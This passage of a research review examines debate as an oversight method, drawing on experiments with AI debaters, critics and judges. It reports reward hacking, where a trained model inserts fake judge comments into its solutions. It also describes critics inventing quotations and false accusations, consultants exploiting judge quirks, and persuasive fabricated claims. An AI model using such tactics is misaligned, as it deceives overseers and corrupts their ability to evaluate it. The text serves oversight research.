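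Any of these could make a human result too optimistic or too pessimistic. Training to win matters most, because it determines what a model does with its skill and speed. Kenton and colleagues point out that the theory of debate guarantees accurate verdicts only after training has converged, when neither debater can do better by arguing differently. Human debaters don't reach that point, and neither do AI models that researchers only instruct to debate.

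### Debaters chosen for persuasiveness

A large experiment from 2024 tested skill and persuasiveness directly. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had AI models debate questions about QuALITY stories that the judges couldn't read. Debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per speech. For the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each speech, and the researchers used the same model to pick the version most likely to persuade a judge. These are the percentages of correct verdicts:

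| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

When the researchers made debaters more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. But making consultants more persuasive made judges less accurate. The researchers suggest that developers had already trained these models to be honest, so the models started out poor at defending false answers and had more room to improve at it.

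Some findings from human debates didn't carry over to AI debates. Judges were overconfident in the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, but underconfident in the AI debates run by Khan and colleagues. Pilots with human debaters also suggested that judges need to ask questions, yet Khan and colleagues found the same accuracy whether or not judges could question the AI debaters. The change of debaters may not explain either difference, because the judges also differed. Khan and colleagues kept only 21 of their 30 recruits after a training period.

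Choosing the best of 16 speeches is a very mild form of training to win. The debaters were also models that tended to be honest, and software marked their genuine quotations. The experiment is therefore better evidence about stronger debaters than about dishonest ones.

Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions from each of nine question sets and found that AI judges gained little from debate without a knowledge gap between debaters and judges. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than on QuALITY. It was clearest when only the debaters could read a text. Picking the best of four speeches didn't help, and neither did holding three rounds instead of one. The researchers called both results mildly negative signs for debate as a training method. They stressed that they hadn't trained any debaters, so the experiment gave little evidence about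 what training would produce.

### Training by self-play

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes how researchers trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, to debate. They first taught it to imitate earlier debates by people and by GPT-4. The model then debated copies of itself about QuALITY stories. At each turn it wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers played out the rest of the debate from both. They trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side.

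After training, the model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31%. Judges became 4 percentage points more accurate (*p* < 10⁻⁶), although the training did not reward the model for helping them find the right answer. The same kind of training made consultants more convincing but did not make their judges more accurate.

The trained debaters almost doubled the number of words they quoted from the story. The trained consultants quoted 70% less, though that trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quotations in their second speech were repeated from their first. Debaters that won more often with the training judge also won more often with a different AI judge (correlation 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had partly learned the quirks of the training judge.

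The researchers also tried to find out what the opponent contributes. They compared debate with three forms of consultancy:

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the two scores averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Most of debate's 9-point advantage over a single consultant came from the judge hearing a case for each answer. At most 2 points came from anything else, including the debaters' replies to each other. This result supports the suspicion that the human debates by Michael and colleagues worked largely by bringing out evidence for both sides. It gives little support to the idea that dishonest debaters lose because their opponents refute them. That idea is the reason to expect debate to work when debaters have no text to quote.

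### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In a newer experiment, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed the hidden text and let the advisers choose their own positions. They compared debate with open consultancy on programming problems and logic puzzles. In debate, a copy of the consultant joined as critic. A weaker model judged whether the answer was right.

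The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge therefore can't score well just by approving everything. They tested five pairs of models:

| Task | Debater and judge | Solved alone by debater | Solved alone by judge | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
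| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions, but it remained significant. In the three pairs that benefited, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before.

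The size of the gap in problem-solving ability didn't predict which pairs would benefit. The second and third pairs had larger gaps than the first, but their critics had nothing useful to add because they were no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their judges also did less of their own checking. In samples of correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. With a critic, it tended to summarise what the critic said instead. In the pairs that benefited, judges nearly always did their own checking.

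Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) fits the same pattern. With one pair of AI advisers, the weakest judge did 6.3% better on average when the advisers worked through their disagreements together than when they debated. Two stronger judges did about 3% to 4% better with debate. Perhaps the weakest judge couldn't make use of an argument between two more capable models.

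For experiments with people, this suggests measuring how often debaters and judges can each pick the right answer on their own before any debate. If the two rates are close, a null result is only weak evidence about whether debate works. Recording whether judges check claims or only repeat them would also help explain why one group of judges benefits from debate and another doesn't.

Speeches after the critic's first response rarely changed the verdict in these experiments. In the pairs that benefited, judges who saw only the solution and that first response agreed with judges of full debates 94% to 99% of the time. However, the models had not been trained to debate, and rebuttals may be more useful once a critic has learned to bluff.

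### What happens over a training run

The clearest evidence on training to win comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting mistakes in the scoring, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge, rather than a person, supplies the score. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself.

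In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The share of favourable votes was the model's reward. In the debate condition, the model also played a critic who read the solution and argued against it before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the share of votes that the solution failed to get. The judge never changed during training. The researchers used the answer key only to measure what was happening, except in a third condition where it replaced the judge:

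| Training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. Without a critic, the model's reward then kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely related to the truth as before, and the model kept its accuracy. This stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

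A human consultant would be unlikely to think of writing the judge's opinion for them, and few human judges would fall for it. But training strengthens any trick that earns reward, so a model trained against people would learn whatever tricks work on them. We can't identify those tricks from an experiment with a few dozen human consultants.

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right. Later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because conceding earned no reward. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems. When the researchers made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. In that setting, letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length.

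The researchers describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) with a less encouraging result. Solutions became more accurate, but critics learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. That experiment used easier problems, most of which the model could already solve before training, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

Tests without training can therefore make debate-style oversight look either worse or better than it is. They miss the main benefit in the DeepMind experiment, that judging stayed reliable while the model was learning to win, and they miss the bluffs the critic learned. Human debate experiments have the same limitation, because even months of practice are a weak substitute for this kind of training.

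One part of the experiment addresses the worry that only honest models have debated so far. The researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction and accuracy recovered to about the normal level, probably because solving the problem was the easiest way to win. The researchers consider this a mild test, since an instruction is easier to abandon than a goal the model has learned. The whole experiment also used mathematics problems, which have right or wrong answers, and a judge closely related to the debaters.

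### Persuasion at machine speed

People can also respond differently to AI debaters because of how much the debaters write. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something else.

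Ordinary online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid research, and AI systems moved them by about 13 points. In another experiment, an AI system raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did, after subtracting what people gave following an unrelated chat.

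Much of this advantage seems to come from quantity. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The limited systems were no more persuasive than elite debaters who had practised against the AI for two sessions (difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

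Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell which persuaders had made things up. This is worrying for consultancy, where nobody contradicts the adviser. It is weaker evidence about debate, because these persuaders had no opponent and the political statements had no correct answer. If each side in a debate can make 37 claims, the honest side can correct more errors, but the judge has to choose which of 74 claims to consider.

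Strict word limits, such as the one Carro and colleagues used, avoid most of this problem, but results obtained under them may not apply to AI debaters with no word limit. The persuasive effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading offers little protection in debate training, because the judge gives a verdict immediately.

### AI groups in place of human groups

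Researchers can also do the reverse and study groups of AI models to learn about groups of people. AI groups cost little to run and can repeat a discussion hundreds of times without fatigue. They sometimes produce results similar to those from human groups.

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) tested small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google using much the same stages as the live crowd that estimated the height of the Eiffel Tower. In one task, the models estimated how many plastic disks were in a jar. The average of a group's separate estimates was typically off by a factor of about 2.8, and the estimate the group agreed on was typically off by a factor of about 2.5.

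Discussion also helped when the models predicted which papers a machine-learning conference had accepted and which teams would win World Cup matches. In a fourth task, they read records of AI agents at work, half of which had a hidden harmful goal. Discussion improved the suspicion ratings in 19 of the 25 harmful cases, and the groups didn't flag any of the harmless ones.

Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion in the two tasks where the researchers tested them. This agrees with the small gains Carro's team found in mixed AI panels but not in panels of copies. The best single model also beat the mixed groups in three of the four tasks, though it wasn't the same model each time. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues therefore recommend mixed groups mainly when nobody knows in advance which model is best.

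Discussion also improved the average estimate in the live crowd, but this doesn't show that AI groups can stand in for human ones, because two groups can have the same average and make different mistakes. For example, if people and AI models are each right on 70 of 100 questions, they may be wrong on the same 30 questions or on 30 completely different ones.

In an earlier experiment on COVID-19 claims, people and GPT-4o were about equally accurate after debate but gave the same verdict on only about two thirds of claims. If both judged the same claims, these figures imply that GPT-4o was right about roughly half of the claims that people got wrong. A developer who used GPT-4o to find the claims most likely to mislead people would have missed many of them.

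The reasons for the improvement may differ as well. A group of people may do better because a shy member speaks up, while AI models may do better because one company's model is good at counting disks. A change to the discussion rules that helps one group might then do nothing for the other. To find out whether an AI group is a good substitute, an experimenter should give both groups the same questions and compare the results question by question. The AI group is useful for trying out designs if discussion corrects people and AI models on the same questions, but not if only the averages match.

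### Questions an opponent chooses

Khan and colleagues found 88% accuracy, averaged over questions they had selected. But a dishonest AI system could lie only about the subjects where lying works.

An experiment measures the judge's average error rate, weighted by how often each question appears. An opponent who chooses the questions can always ask the one the judge is most likely to get wrong, which may have been very rare in the experiment or missing from it. The average therefore places no useful upper limit on the error rate that an opponent could cause.

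Suppose one false claim in 1,000 fools every judge and the others fool nobody. An experiment with 200 randomly chosen false claims has an 82% chance of including none of the claims that fool judges, in which case the judges would appear perfectly accurate. An AI system that tries 5,000 claims during training has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one, which it can then use repeatedly. Adding more judges per claim wouldn't make the experiment any more likely to include one of these claims.

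The experiment could give an upper limit on the error rate if something restricted the opponent. If no question can come up more than *c* times as often as in the laboratory, and the judges and arguments are otherwise the same, the error rate can't be more than *c* times the laboratory rate. With a laboratory rate of 12% and *c* = 3, it could reach 36%. With *c* = 10, the formula gives 120%, which sets no limit. Nobody knows a reasonable value of *c* for a system that can write whatever it likes.

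The same problem arises when the question is fixed, because the opponent still chooses the argument. People may judge most arguments about a medical treatment well but still be fooled by one misleading comparison.

Experimenters could deliberately look for bad cases by paying people, or training a model, to find false claims that judges accept. They would then need to show the most successful claims to new judges, because some will have fooled the first judges by chance. If the new judges also accept them, the experimenters have found a real weakness in the protocol. If the search finds nothing, the protocol may be sound, or the searchers may not have been good enough.

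### What human experiments can still do

Despite these differences, people are still the right subjects for studying human judges, because AI judges have been a poor guide to how people judge. In the debates run by Khan's team, human judges were 12 points more accurate than the AI judge, and Carro and colleagues found that debate improved human verdicts but seldom improved those of AI models. A protocol that depends on people noticing contradictions therefore has to be tested on people.

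Developers will probably use AI judges for most training, as the DeepMind researchers did, because people are too slow. The biases that experiments find in people can still matter when no person reads the debate, because AI judges may learn from people. The judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts from two earlier debate experiments. If those people had consistently trusted the side with more quotations, the AI judge could have learned the same habit and rewarded debaters thousands of times for quoting more.

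Human experiments are also a cheap way to reject a bad protocol. Researchers discovered the problem of obfuscated arguments through the physics debates at OpenAI, without training a model, and went back to redesign the rules. Learning the same thing from a large model already trained to argue this way would have cost much more.

A win for a human liar doesn't necessarily refute a protocol, though, because the honest debater may have argued badly. When Khan and colleagues examined human judges' wrong verdicts in AI debates, the most common cause was a weak case for the right answer. For a failure to be convincing evidence against the protocol, the experimenter should give the honest side every advantage, such as a full worked solution, several teammates and a day to prepare. If judges still side with the liar, better honest debaters are unlikely to fix the protocol.

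People can also judge what a trained model has learned. A developer could save debates from the beginning and end of a training run and show them to people who don't know which is which. If the AI judge approves of more and more speeches while people become less accurate, the model has learned to mislead both. If only the AI judge gets worse, the model's misleading tactics don't work on people, and human reviewers could help catch them. Detecting a fall in people's accuracy from 84% to 74% would take about 256 verdicts from each stage, or roughly $2,300 at the detective study's basic rate of pay.
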